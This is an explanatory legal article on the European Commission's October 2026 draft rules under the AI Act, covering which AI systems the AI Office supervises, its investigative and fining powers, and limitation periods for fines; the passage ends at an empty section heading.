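# The EU's October 2026 draft rules on restarting the time limit for AI Act fines

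## What did the European Commission propose in October 2026?

On 12 October 2026 the European Commission, the executive body of the European Union, published a draft regulation on how it would run cases under the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The draft covers cases against companies whose AI products the Commission supervises directly. It lists the steps in an investigation that would restart the five-year time limit for fines, sets an outer limit of ten years, and specifies who on the company's side may read the evidence. The draft is not yet binding.

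### The AI Act and the AI Office

The Commission proposed the AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, in 2021, and it was published in the EU's Official Journal on 12 July 2024. Like every EU regulation, it applies directly in all member states. It sorts AI products by risk. It bans a few practices and sets detailed requirements for products it classes as high-risk. Some other products only have to disclose that they are AI, and the rest face no obligations. The rules take effect in stages. According to a timeline last updated in October 2026 in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the first bans have applied since February 2025 and most other rules since 2 August 2026, and the last of the high-risk rules will apply from 2 August 2028.

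Partway through this rollout, the EU changed the Act with Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of 8 July 2026, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI (the 2026 amendment). The amendment postponed the high-risk rules and added Articles 75a to 75d, which cover how the Commission investigates certain AI products and punishes breaches. The October draft fills in details that Articles 75c and 75d leave open.

Those articles give their powers to "the AI Office", a department of the Commission with its own staff. The AI Office has no separate legal existence, because Article 3 of the Act, which contains the definitions, provides that a reference to the AI Office is a reference to the Commission. A fine from the AI Office is therefore a fine from the Commission, and a company that objects to it goes to the Court of Justice of the European Union. In the official wording of the amendment, which the Future of Life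 Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, Article 75(1) makes "the AI Office" exclusively competent for certain AI products. The October draft restates that provision with "the Commission" in place of "the AI Office", but the power stays with the same body.

### AI systems and AI models

The October draft depends on the Act's distinction between AI systems and general-purpose AI models. A general-purpose AI model can do many tasks and be built into many products. Large language models are the familiar case, and the European Parliament cites OpenAI's GPTs, Google's Gemini and the models of the French company Mistral. An AI system is the working product that users or other software interact with. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that contains a GPT model. To turn a model into a system, a developer has to add at least an interface, and usually instructions, filters and connections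 to other software. The same model can be used in thousands of systems, many of them from companies its maker has never dealt with.

The model and the chatbot carry different duties. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* (2026) lists the main ones. Providers of general-purpose models must document certain information about them, put a copyright policy in place and publish a summary of their training content. A chatbot's provider must make clear to users that they are dealing with a machine. A company that builds both has both sets of duties, and the Commission would punish breaches under Article 101 of the Act for the model and Article 75c for the chatbot.

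Cases about models already have their own procedural rules, in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) (the model proceedings regulation), which the Commission adopted on 20 July 2026 and which took effect on 10 August. The October draft is the counterpart for AI systems. The official titles are hard to tell apart. The July regulation's title refers to "detailed arrangements for the conduct of certain proceedings by the Commission" and the October draft's title to "practical and specific arrangements" for the same thing. Only the article numbers at the end show that they cover different cases.

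News coverage added to the confusion between AI models and AI systems. The marketing news site PPC Land covered the Commission's March draft of the model rules under an accurate headline, *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026). In October, the same site covered the new draft in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026), with Google and Meta in the headline and "platform and model operators" in the line below it. Rijo is more careful in the body of the article, where he explains that the draft covers two kinds of AI systems: those built on a model from the same company or group, and those that are part of the largest online platforms and search engines. He also notes that the draft names no company. Google and Meta are his own examples, though they are reasonable guesses about whom the rules would affect.

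On 29 August 2026, the AI Office used its investigative powers under the Act for the first time (Mondaq, *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, 2026). It sent formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models, including more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training content. If one of those requests leads to a case over the provider's duties for its model, the July regulation governs that case. The October draft would not apply, even if the same company also runs a chatbot.

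### Time limits, restarts and pauses

A limitation period is the time an authority has to impose a penalty, or to collect one. Most legal systems have such periods, for practical reasons. Witnesses forget, staff leave and companies delete old records, so a defence becomes harder each year. People and firms also need to know at some point that an old matter is closed, and a deadline gives the authority a reason to act promptly. In the recitals of the model proceedings regulation, the Commission gives its reason as "legal certainty".

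Investigations of large companies can take years, and a rigid deadline would reward a company for delaying. Legal systems therefore let certain events move the deadline, either by interrupting the period or by suspending it. An interruption restarts the full period. A suspension pauses it, and the remaining time runs once the suspension ends.

Suppose a plumber has three years to sue over an unpaid bill, and two have passed. If the customer then admits the debt in a letter and the law treats this as an interruption, the plumber has a fresh three years from the date of the letter. If the customer admits nothing but the two negotiate for six months, and the law treats negotiations as a suspension, the plumber still has one year left when the talks fail. Repeated suspensions extend the deadline only by the total length of the pauses, but repeated interruptions, each shortly before the deadline,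 could extend it indefinitely unless the law sets an outer limit.

The five-year time limits come from the Act itself, not the October draft. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the governments of the member states, wrote them into Article 75c(8) through the 2026 amendment. There is a five-year limit for using the powers in Article 75c, including the power to fine, and another for enforcing a decision once it is final. Under the same paragraph, the Commission must specify both periods in an implementing act, "including the circumstances in which the limitation periods shall be interrupted". The Commission therefore had to write a rule on restarts, but it could choose which events would count and how far restarts could extend the period.

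### The draft itself

The document is dated 12 October 2026 and has the reference number Ares(2026)9589403 in the Commission's register of documents. According to Rijo, it has a cover sheet and nine numbered pages, with four recitals (the opening paragraphs that give the reasons for an EU law) and nine articles (the rules themselves) in four chapters.

The draft covers access to the file, the protection of business secrets, and time limits. Access to the file is the right of an accused company to see the evidence the authority has gathered. Article 75d of the Act already grants that right, "under the terms of a negotiated disclosure", and the draft sets out the practical details, under which mainly outside advisers would read confidential material. The file may hold documents from competitors and customers as well as from the accused company, and they have an interest in keeping prices, plans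 or source code from rivals. On time limits, six investigative steps would each restart the five-year period for fines, up to a cap of ten years.

Under Article 75d(3), the Commission "may" adopt implementing acts on the file, but under Article 75c(8), the implementing act on time limits "shall" specify the periods. Until the Commission adopts that implementing act, the AI Act sets two five-year periods for AI systems but does not list the events that interrupt them.

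The draft carries the usual disclaimer that the Commission has not yet adopted or endorsed it, and that any views in it are "the preliminary views of the Commission services". The services are the Commission's departments, as distinct from the Commissioners, who take the formal decisions.

### From draft to law

An implementing regulation is a binding act in which the Commission sets out how an existing EU law is to apply. The Commission's departments write a draft and usually open it to public comment for four weeks. The draft then goes to a committee of member state officials, chaired by a Commission official. Under Article 98 of the AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 98*, the committee follows Regulation (EU) No 182/2011, the general EU law on how member states control the Commission's use of such powers. In the procedure that Article 98 refers to, the committee votes by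 qualified majority, which requires at least 55% of the member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. If the committee votes in favour, the Commission adopts the act. If it votes against, the Commission cannot adopt the text as it stands but may amend it or take it to an appeal committee. If there is no qualified majority either way, the Commission may usually adopt the act. The European Parliament has no vote. After adoption, the act appears in the Official Journal and becomes binding on the date it specifies.

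Article 98 prescribes this voting procedure only where another provision of the Act refers to it, but Article 75d(3), the basis for the October draft, does not. The Commission still seems to intend to consult the committee, since its consultation page for the draft lists a committee, numbered C129100. It also consulted the committee on the model proceedings regulation, whose recitals record that the measures accord with the opinion of the Artificial Intelligence Committee.

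The public could comment on the October draft from 12 October until midnight, Brussels time, on 9 November 2026, and the Commission planned to adopt the final text in the fourth quarter of the year. That schedule is tight compared with how long the earlier regulation took. PPC Land reported in March that comments on that regulation would close on 9 April and that adoption would come in the second quarter, but the Commission adopted it on 20 July, 102 days after the comments closed. The same interval would put adoption of the October draft in the second half of February 2027. This draft may well be adopted sooner, because it covers less ground and has no technical rules on how to test a model.

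The regulation was still a draft in early December 2026, and no report of an adopted or revised text had appeared. The latest document to deal with it directly is *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced technology. The feedback, dated 19 November, treats the text as a proposal open to changes and describes it as concerning AI systems. Risto Uuk, one of its two authors, also writes a fortnightly newsletter on the Act, and his 24 November issue, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, does not list an adoption among the official developments.

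A delay into 2027 would make little difference to the Commission on time limits. The Act's oldest bans have applied only since 2 February 2025, so no five-year period for breaking them can run out before February 2030. The rules on access to the file are more urgent, because a company needs to see the evidence as soon as it has to answer the Commission's suspicions, which could happen in the AI Office's first case over an AI system.

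## Which companies and AI systems would the rules cover?

The October draft applies only to cases that the AI Office can bring under Article 75(1) of the AI Act. That paragraph, as amended by the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), makes the AI Office "exclusively competent" for two categories of AI system. National market surveillance authorities, which check whether products on sale comply with EU law, remain responsible for all other systems except those of the EU's own institutions. These authorities follow their own countries' procedures and penalty rules, so the draft would not govern their cases.

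### The two categories

The first category covers AI systems built on a general-purpose AI model by the same provider that developed the model. A provider is, roughly, a company that develops an AI product, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The category also covers systems whose model comes from another provider in the same undertaking, EU law's term for an economic unit, which can include a parent company and its subsidiaries. A group therefore cannot avoid the AI Office by having one subsidiary train the model and another sell the chatbot.

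The second category covers AI systems that are, or form part of, a very large online platform or search engine, regardless of who built the model. The Commission designates these services under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online services, because they reach at least 45 million users a month in the EU. The German fashion retailer Zalando is one of them, so if it added a shopping assistant that ran on a licensed model, the assistant would come under the AI Office, while a small shop with the same assistant would deal with a national authority.

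Four kinds of system are exempt from the first category:

- systems related to products under the EU product laws in Annex I of the Act, such as toys, lifts, medical devices and cars;
- systems in point 2 of Annex III, which are safety components of critical infrastructure such as road traffic and the supply of water, gas and electricity;
- systems that law enforcement bodies, border agencies or financial institutions provide, "insofar as those AI systems fall under Article 74(6)";
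- systems in point 8 of Annex III that concern the administration of justice, such as tools that help judges research and interpret the law.

The third exception is awkwardly worded, but the condition that a system be directly connected with financial services probably applies only to financial institutions. Article 74(6) sets that condition for leaving these institutions' high-risk AI systems to the national financial supervisor, and police and border authorities appear in a different paragraph of Article 74. The fourth exception leaves out the systems in point 8 that are meant to influence elections, which stay with the AI Office if they otherwise belong to the first category.

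None of the exceptions applies to the second category, so the AI Office supervises an AI system that is part of a designated platform even if the same system would have been exempt as a standalone product.

Article 75(1) also separates providers from deployers, the organisations that use an AI system in their work. The AI Office supervises a deployer only if it is also the system's provider or belongs to the same undertaking as the provider. When an insurer uses ChatGPT to answer customers' letters, the AI Office supervises OpenAI and a national authority supervises the insurer.

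The deployer rule can split supervision of one chatbot between the AI Office and a national authority. Suppose a designated platform embeds another company's finished chatbot and keeps that company's name on it. The AI Office would supervise the supplier, but a national authority would supervise the platform's use of the chatbot, because the platform is a deployer from a different undertaking. If the platform put its own name on the chatbot, it would normally count as the provider, and supervision would not be split.

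### Why the Commission took these systems over

Lawmakers explained the first category in recital 31. The Commission already had exclusive power over general-purpose models, and lawmakers wanted more coherent supervision of the systems linked to those models because the systems reach so many people. The argument is strongest where one company makes both the model and the system. If a chatbot gives dangerous answers, the cause may lie in the model's training or in the filters around the model, and an authority that can examine only one of the two may not find it.

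This category extends a competence that the AI Office already had over systems and models by the same provider. It now also covers those by different companies in one group, a change that lawmakers describe in recital 31 as a refinement. The category is therefore less new than some coverage implied, such as Rijo's statement that neither category was in the Act as published in 2024.

The second category exists because the Commission already supervises the largest platforms under the DSA. Without the change, an AI feature on Instagram could have led to both a Commission case under the DSA and a national case under the AI Act. Recital 32 also mentions the potential of such services to cause "complex and large societal harms". Lawmakers intended the risk assessments and audits required by the DSA to be the starting point for assessing AI on these platforms, though the AI Office can still investigate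 breaches of the AI Act afterwards.

During the negotiations, member states tried to limit how the AI Office would use its new role. The Council's first compromise text would have required the office to open proceedings whenever it had a reasonable suspicion. The second, which Cyprus's Council presidency proposed in February 2026, made this optional, according to Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers*. The second text also let companies decline to answer a "simple request" for information, but not give distorted answers. In return, the governments accepted broad inspection powers. The final law still says that the AI Office "may" start an investigation, so a national authority with strong evidence against a chatbot cannot force the office to act.

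Twenty-one governments sent written comments on that second text (Council of the European Union, *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text*, 2026). Ireland asked for a separate definition of "financial institution", perhaps as a list of the relevant laws. The final amendment did not add one, so the limits of the exception for banks still depend on Article 74(6). Member states' ambassadors confirmed the compromise on 13 May 2026 (Council of the European Union, *Letter sent to the European Parliament*, 2026), and the new Article 75(1) took effect on 27 July.

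### How the definition applies to real products

**Google's Gemini app** belongs to the first category, because Google makes both the app and the Gemini models behind it. The app has no entry of its own on the European Commission's list of designated services, updated on 6 November 2026, but it only has to fit one category to be covered. The only doubt concerns phones. Annex I includes the EU's law on radio equipment, which covers smartphones, and Article 75(1) does not define how closely an AI system must be linked to a product to be "related" to it. Google could therefore argue that an assistant it installs on phones is exempt. That argument looks weak for an app that people can also open in a browser.

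**AI answers in Google Search** fall into both categories. They run on Google's own models, so they meet the first, and they are part of a search engine that the Commission designated in April 2023, so they also meet the second. Google Search has 364 million monthly users in the EU. The AI Office would remain in charge even if Google switched to another company's model.

**Meta's assistant inside Facebook or Instagram** falls into the second category. Both services were in the first round of designations, which the European Commission announced in *Digital Services Act* (2023). The list has no entry for a standalone Meta AI app, so the AI Office would supervise one only under the first category, which requires the model to be Meta's own. The assistant in WhatsApp is harder to place. The Commission designated WhatsApp in January 2026, but a designation does not always cover the whole app.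 Snapchat's covers its social network but not its messaging. If WhatsApp's also excludes messaging, an assistant in private chats would have to qualify under the first category too.

**ChatGPT** is in the first category because OpenAI makes both the product and the GPT models it runs on. At least part of it is probably in the second category too, because the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. It was the first AI assistant to receive that status. It is unclear whether the designation covers the whole chatbot or only its web search.

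The Commission's description of ChatGPT suggests that the search engine designation covers the whole product. In a statement quoted in Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA*, it called ChatGPT "an AI system" and a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine. OpenAI's statement in PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Faces Greater Regulatory Oversight by EU* (2026) refers more narrowly to "ChatGPT search", and the 159.1 million monthly users on the Commission's list are users of the search function. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, also reads the designation as limited to the part of ChatGPT that retrieves information.

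Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, leave the question open. They note that the chat function does not necessarily search the web, but argue that it might still count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess under the DSA. The decision might settle the question, but the Commission had not published it by early November.

The answer matters little for the October draft, because the first category already covers the chat function. It could matter where an exception applies. For example, if OpenAI added a legal research mode for judges, that mode would be exempt as a first-category system and would go to a national authority. If it counted as part of a designated search engine, it would stay with the AI Office.

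**A Microsoft assistant built on an OpenAI model** is outside the first category, because different companies made the model and the product. Microsoft has a large investment in OpenAI, but an investment makes two companies a single undertaking only if it gives one decisive influence over the other's behavior. A standalone Copilot app on an OpenAI model would therefore normally fall under a national authority. The same assistant inside Bing would fall under the AI Office, because Bing is a designated search engine with 119 million monthly users. So would an assistant inside LinkedIn, a designated platform that Microsoft also owns.

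The AI Office would supervise the standalone app if Microsoft replaced the OpenAI model with one of its own. Article 75(1) has no rule for an assistant that uses several models and picks one for each question. It could be read to mean that a single in-house model puts the whole product under the AI Office, or that the AI Office would have to show that the in-house model was involved in the suspected breach. Neither the amendment nor its recitals settle this, and the question is likely to come up because a company can change the models behind a product without its users noticing.

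**A bank's chatbot that uses a bought-in model** stays with a national authority, because the bank did not make the model and its website is not a designated platform. The exception for financial institutions would matter only if the bank had trained a general-purpose model itself, and even then it would cover only high-risk systems, such as one that scores customers' creditworthiness. An ordinary customer service chatbot is usually not high-risk. Read literally, the rules would therefore have the AI Office supervise such a bank's chatbot and the financial supervisor oversee its credit scoring. Lawmakers are unlikely to have wanted that result, but few banks train their own general-purpose models, so it may never arise.

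Some of these answers will change as the Commission updates its list. It added Reddit and Roblox on the same day as ChatGPT, so any AI features built into those two services came under the AI Office. In May 2025 it ended the designation of the adult site Stripchat. Article 75(1) does not specify what happens to an open case when a service joins or leaves the list.

### What national authorities still do

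National authorities cannot run their own cases against the systems in Article 75(1), but an authority with "well-founded and sufficient reasons" to suspect a breach can ask the AI Office to look into it. The request must name the company and set out the facts, the rules at issue and the grounds for suspicion. The AI Office then has four months to say that it will use its powers or explain why it won't. If it acts, it must keep national authorities informed of major developments.

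A second provision, Article 75a(2), lets a national authority send a request when it only has "reason to suspect" a breach, but sets no deadline for the answer. An authority that wants an answer within four months should therefore prepare the fuller request.

The AI Office also shares information with national authorities. The provider of a high-risk system supervised by the AI Office must report serious incidents to it, and the AI Office passes the details to the authority in the country where the provider or its legal representative is based. Before restricting a system on a national market or withdrawing it, the AI Office must notify the authority responsible for that market. It can also ask national authorities to carry out inspections on its behalf, under their national law.

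For a product built on another company's model, such as the bank's chatbot, the national authority runs the case, but the evidence it needs may be with a model provider that only the AI Office supervises. Article 75(3), which the 2026 amendment left in place, lets an authority ask the AI Office to enforce access if it cannot finish investigating a high-risk system because it cannot get information about the model. The bank's chatbot would probably not qualify, because it is not high-risk.

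### One company, two sets of rules

A company that makes both a model and a chatbot can face two AI Act cases at once. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers general image tools if such output is reasonably foreseeable and the provider has not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. A company could face one case over its chatbot producing these images and another if the AI Office finds that it never published the required summary of its model's training content.

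Once adopted, the October draft would govern the case over the images, and the model proceedings regulation would govern the case over the missing summary. The AI Office would run both cases, and the company would have to track a separate file and limitation period for each. If the company had licensed the model from someone else and its chatbot was not part of a designated service, a national authority would handle the case over the images and the AI Office would pursue the model's maker over the summary.

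The AI Office could probably use evidence from the product case in the model case. Article 75a(8) limits the use of information gathered about an AI system to "the purpose of this Regulation", and the same regulation sets the duties of model providers.

The DSA can add a third case. The Commission has been investigating the chatbot Grok on the social network X under that law since January 2026. X is a designated platform, so Grok is also in the second category of Article 75(1), and the company behind it has separate duties for the model. The limits on sharing evidence are stricter here, because under recital 32 the authorities may use information from a DSA case in an AI Act case, or vice versa, only if the company agrees. They should also consider any final fine for the same conduct, so that the total stays proportionate.

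## What could the AI Office do to a company in breach?

The AI Office can demand documents, search a company's premises, order it to change an AI system or withdraw it from the EU market, and fine it up to 7% of its worldwide annual turnover. Articles 75a to 75c of the AI Act grant these powers, with the official wording in EUR-Lex's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). The October draft adds no new powers. Mondaq points out that the AI Office has so far concentrated on model providers. There is therefore no precedent yet for how it would run a case about an AI system.

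Many of the powers in Article 75a come from Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, the EU's general law on market surveillance. Lawmakers wrote that law mainly for physical goods, and the version on EUR-Lex (2024) still covers destroying products and attaching warnings to them. According to Recital 33 of the 2026 amendment, the general version of a power applies unless Articles 75a to 75c set specific conditions for it, in which case the AI Office cannot avoid those conditions by relying on the general version.

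### Gathering the evidence

A case may start with a national authority's request, an incident report or a complaint from the public. The Commission has launched one online tool for complaints and another for whistleblowers, according to The Brussels Times. The AI Office can also act on its own initiative, and can use its powers before formally opening an investigation.

The AI Office might begin by examining the product. Market surveillance authorities may acquire samples "under a cover identity" and reverse-engineer them. For a chatbot, officials could presumably open ordinary accounts and test how it behaves. The company would not have to do anything at this stage and might not notice.

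The AI Office can send a company a request for information, asking for technical documents, access to embedded software, and details of suppliers and distribution. It must give the legal basis and purpose of the request, specify what it wants and set a deadline. For high-risk systems, Article 74 of the Act also gives it access to training data and, if other checks have not been enough, to source code.

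A company may ignore a simple request for information, but it can be fined up to 1% of turnover if it gives an incorrect or misleading answer. A request by decision is binding, although the company can challenge it before the Court of Justice. A company that ignores a request by decision can be fined up to 3% of turnover and face a daily penalty payment. If it gives an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer, the fine is capped at 1%.

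The maximum fine for not answering is therefore three times the maximum for a bad answer, but the Act does not clearly separate the two. A company that hands over a few pages and withholds the rest would argue for the 1% ceiling. The AI Office could respond that the company had failed to comply with the decision, which puts the ceiling at 3%.

The AI Office can also order a company to give it access to an AI system and explain how the system works. It can separately order the company to keep data and documents. That could matter early in a case about a chatbot, because the best evidence may be in conversation logs that the company would otherwise delete after a few weeks. Disobeying either order can bring a fine of up to 3%. It is less clear whether disobedience can also bring daily penalty payments, because the list in Article 75c(5) does not mention these orders. To impose those payments,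 the AI Office would have to rely on the list's first item, which covers refusing "to submit to an investigation".

Inspections are the most intrusive step. Officials may enter a company's business premises in the EU, examine and copy records, ask staff for explanations and record the answers. They may also seal rooms and files while the inspection lasts. They do not have to warn the company, but they must tell the national authority beforehand. During the inspection, they must explain its subject and purpose, the possible fines and the right to go to court.

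A company that refuses to let the officials in faces a fine of up to 3% and daily penalty payments. The national authority must help them enter, with police if necessary. Some countries require a judge's permission first. The judge may check whether the planned measures are arbitrary or excessive, but may not demand the AI Office's case file or decide whether the inspection is needed. Only the Court of Justice can review the legality of the AI Office's decision.

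The AI Office has the right to enter a company's premises only within the EU, which limits it when the company's engineers and servers are in California. It can partly make up for this by inspecting remotely and demanding documents no matter where the company stores them.

### Opening an investigation and reaching a settlement

The AI Office may open a formal investigation by decision once it has reasonable grounds to suspect a breach, and it must notify the company. It can already demand documents and inspect premises before then, so the main practical effect of opening an investigation is that the company can offer commitments, which are promises to change its system or its conduct. Under the October draft, some steps in an investigation would also restart the five-year time limit for fines.

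Before requiring changes, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company. The company can decline, and the Act sets no penalty for doing so. In the dialogue, the company can find out what would satisfy the AI Office and propose commitments.

If the AI Office accepts the commitments, it makes them binding and declares that there are no further grounds for action. The company avoids both a fine and a formal finding that it broke the law, and the AI Office gets a result faster than it would by proving its case. The AI Office must publish the decision, including the company's name.

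The AI Office can reopen the case if the facts change materially, if the company breaks its commitments, or if it supplied incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. A broken commitment can itself bring a fine of up to 3% and daily penalty payments. If the original suspicion concerned a banned practice, reopening the case would bring back the risk of a 7% fine.

If the AI Office considers a company's proposed commitments inadequate, it must reject them in a reasoned decision "when concluding the proceedings". The company might therefore not get the formal reasons until the case ends, although it would probably learn informally much earlier that its offer had failed.

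### Preliminary findings and the decision

Without a settlement, the AI Office must send the company its preliminary findings before it can establish a breach. These findings must explain the measures it is considering or thinks the company should take. The company may then respond and ask to see the evidence. Under Article 18 of the market surveillance regulation, it must normally have at least 10 working days to respond. This minimum is very short for a complicated case. A company that doesn't respond commits no offence, but the AI Office will decide without hearing its side.

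If the AI Office concludes that there was no breach, it must close the case by decision. Otherwise it adopts a non-compliance decision, in which it can order the company to correct the breach within a reasonable period and can impose a fine. The company must tell the AI Office how it plans to comply, and report again once it has made the changes.

Besides fining a company, the AI Office can require a warning to users, set conditions for offering the system, or order the company to withdraw it. The Act defines a recall as including "disabling the use" of a system (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), so recalling an online chatbot would in practice mean switching it off for users in the EU. Any such measure must be proportionate, so failing to tell users that they are talking to a machine would hardly justify a shutdown.

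It is uncertain how fast the AI Office could act in an emergency. Articles 75a to 75c contain no express power to order temporary measures while a case is pending. But the AI Office can order corrective action under the market surveillance regulation, which allows an authority to act first and hear the company afterwards if health, safety or another public interest makes the matter urgent. Article 75c(5) lists corrective action separately from non-compliance decisions, which suggests that the AI Office could order corrective action without a non-compliance decision. A company would probably object that the AI Office was skipping the preliminary findings, and recital 33 gives that objection some support.

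The AI Office may also recover from the company the full cost of its work on a breach, including staff and technical resources. If the company challenges a fine, the Court of Justice may cancel, reduce or increase it.

### How high the fines can go

Article 75c(4) uses the ceilings in Article 99, which also apply to fines by national authorities. For a large company, each ceiling is a percentage of worldwide annual turnover or a fixed amount, whichever is higher. The last column shows the ceiling for a company with a turnover of €100 billion.

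| Breach | Ceiling | Maximum at €100 billion turnover |
|---|---|---|
| Using or selling AI for a banned practice | 7% or €35 million | €7 billion |
| Breaking any other duty under the Act, an order of the AI Office or a binding commitment | 3% or €15 million | €3 billion |
| Giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request | 1% or €7.5 million | €1 billion |

The middle row covers more breaches for the AI Office than it would under Article 99 alone. Article 99(4) lists particular duties, such as those of providers of high-risk systems, but Article 75c(4) extends the 3% ceiling to "any applicable provision" of the Act. The AI Office could therefore fine a company for doing nothing to support AI literacy among its staff, a duty that Article 99(4) does not list.

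The ceiling on fines for banned practices probably remains 7%, although "any applicable provision", read on its own, would include the bans and reduce their ceiling to 3%. The same paragraph refers to Article 99(3), which only sets the 7% ceiling, and that reference would be pointless if the lower ceiling applied.

The maximum fine for small and medium-sized companies is the lower of the fixed amount and the percentage of turnover. The 2026 amendment extended this rule to small mid-caps, companies that have just outgrown that group, except for banned practices. A small mid-cap with an annual turnover of €100 million can therefore be fined up to €3 million for an ordinary breach, but up to €35 million for a banned practice.

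These are maximum amounts, and the AI Office must consider the circumstances before it decides on a fine. Article 99(7) lists factors such as how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, how many people it affected and what the company gained from it. Reporting the problem, cooperating and limiting the harm can count in the company's favour.

The same list includes whether the company acted intentionally or negligently. Article 101 makes intent or negligence a precondition for fines concerning models. Article 75c sets no such condition for systems, although Mondaq treats it as applying to both. Mondaq may still turn out to be right, because in its 2023 *Deutsche Wohnen* judgment the Court of Justice considered a similar list of factors in the EU's data protection law and held that an authority could fine a company only for an intentional or negligent breach.

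### Daily penalty payments

The AI Office can use periodic penalty payments to put pressure on a company that is still refusing to answer a binding request, admit inspectors, take corrective action, keep its commitments or obey a non-compliance decision. They differ from fines, which punish past breaches. The payments run from a date set in the AI Office's decision, and the Act does not limit their total.

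The daily limit is awkwardly worded. The maximum per day is 5% of "the average daily income or worldwide annual turnover" for the previous financial year. This can be read in at least three ways:

- **5% of average daily turnover.** A company with €100 billion in annual turnover makes about €274 million a day, so the limit would be about €13.7 million a day. Thirty days of refusal would cost up to €411 million.
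- **5% of annual turnover for each day.** If "average daily" belongs only to "income", the limit for the same company would be €5 billion a day, and 20 days would use up a whole year's turnover.
- **5% of average daily income, with income meaning profit.** If the company made a profit of €20 billion, the limit would be about €2.7 million a day. The clause does not specify who chooses between income and turnover.

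The first reading is almost certainly right. Payments must be "effective and proportionate", and €5 billion for a day's delay could not be proportionate. Lawmakers seem to have copied the wording from Article 76 of the DSA. Article 52 of the same law, on penalties by national authorities, refers more clearly to 5% of "average daily worldwide turnover or income". "Income" was probably meant to cover organisations that have no turnover in the usual sense, such as charities, rather than to give companies with low profits a discount. Rijo calls the clause a "5% daily penalty power", which is easy to mistake for the second reading.

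### Which duties already apply

The AI Office can punish a breach only if the duty existed at the time. For the AI systems it supervises, the main dates are:

- **2 February 2025:** the original bans, on practices such as harmful manipulation, and the duty to support AI literacy among staff.
- **2 August 2026:** the transparency duties. Chatbots must make clear that they are machines, companies must label deepfakes, and AI-generated content needs a machine-readable mark.
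- **2 December 2026:** the bans on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. The marking duty also began on this date for generative systems that were on the market before 2 August 2026.
- **2 December 2027:** the requirements for high-risk systems in Annex III of the Act, such as tools that screen job applicants, grade students or assess creditworthiness.
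- **2 August 2028:** the requirements for high-risk systems in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices.

Because the rules start later for existing generative systems, one provider can be in breach while another with a similar product is not. Suppose two companies each offered an image generator that did not mark its output in October 2026. The company that launched its generator in September 2026 was in breach, but the one whose generator had been on the market since 2025 was not yet in breach.

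The Act's bans began in February 2025, but its chapter on penalties has applied only since 2 August 2025. A fine for a violation that ended before August would probably conflict with the principle that a penalty must exist when the offence takes place.

The high-risk rules are also more lenient for older products. A hiring tool already on the market when the rules start will have to meet them only if its design later changes significantly. A tool meant for public authorities will have to meet them by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A provider that replaces the underlying model every few months may struggle to argue that the design hasn't changed significantly.

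The 2028 date will rarely matter to the AI Office because it does not supervise systems related to regulated products unless they are part of a designated platform or search engine. Until December 2027, its cases about AI systems will therefore mostly concern banned practices and transparency.

### When the Digital Services Act also applies

The Commission opened its DSA investigation into Grok on X in January 2026 after manipulated sexual images and possible child sexual abuse material appeared on the platform, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The AI Act's new bans could not apply to the January incidents because they started on 2 December. If the same problem continued after that date, a second case would be possible under the Act.

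Recital 32 of the 2026 amendment describes how the Commission should handle such an overlap. The Commission's DSA officials may ask the AI Office for an opinion on an AI risk assessment or on whether a ban applies. The authorities should also exchange views regularly.

The authorities need the company's consent to reuse information from one case in the other, and the company has little reason to give it unless the information helps it. Refusing would probably delay the second case more than block it, because the AI Office can use its own powers to request the same documents again. The Court of Justice accepted a similar approach in competition law in its 1989 *Dow Benelux* judgment. The Commission could not use documents from one investigation as evidence in another, but it could open a new inquiry because of what it had seen and gather the evidence again.

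The consent rule has an uncertain legal basis because it is in a recital, which explains a law but does not create binding duties. Article 75a(8), which is binding, limits the use of such information to the purposes of the AI Act and makes no exception for consent. A company that agreed to share its documents could hardly complain afterwards, but a competitor whose secrets were in the same file might object.

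The recital also requires respect for *ne bis in idem*, the principle that nobody should be punished twice for the same offence. In its 2022 *bpost* judgment, however, about a Belgian postal company that two authorities had fined, the Court of Justice allowed a second penalty for the same facts under certain conditions. The two laws must have different aims, companies must be able to foresee the double penalty, the authorities must coordinate their cases closely in time, and the total penalty must match the seriousness of the conduct.

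The conditions matter because the combined fines could, in theory, be very large. The DSA allows fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. If an image generator broke both laws, a company with €100 billion in turnover could therefore face up to €6 billion under the DSA and €7 billion under the AI Act. Under recital 32, the first fine must be taken into account only if it comes from a "final decision", which might exclude a fine that the company is still fighting in court. Article 99(7) is more favourable to the company because it covers fines that other authorities have "already" applied for the same activity, whether or not they are final.

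## How would the five-year time limit start, restart and end?

The five-year limit for fines runs from the day of the breach or, if the breach continues or recurs, from the day it ends. Only this period and its starting point are already law. Paragraph 8 of artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75c* contains both but does not list restarting steps, set an outer limit or provide for pauses. The draft's six restarting steps and ten-year cap are still proposals. The Commission could therefore revise the rules on restarts later with another implementing regulation, but only the Parliament and the Council could change the five years.

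### When the five years begin

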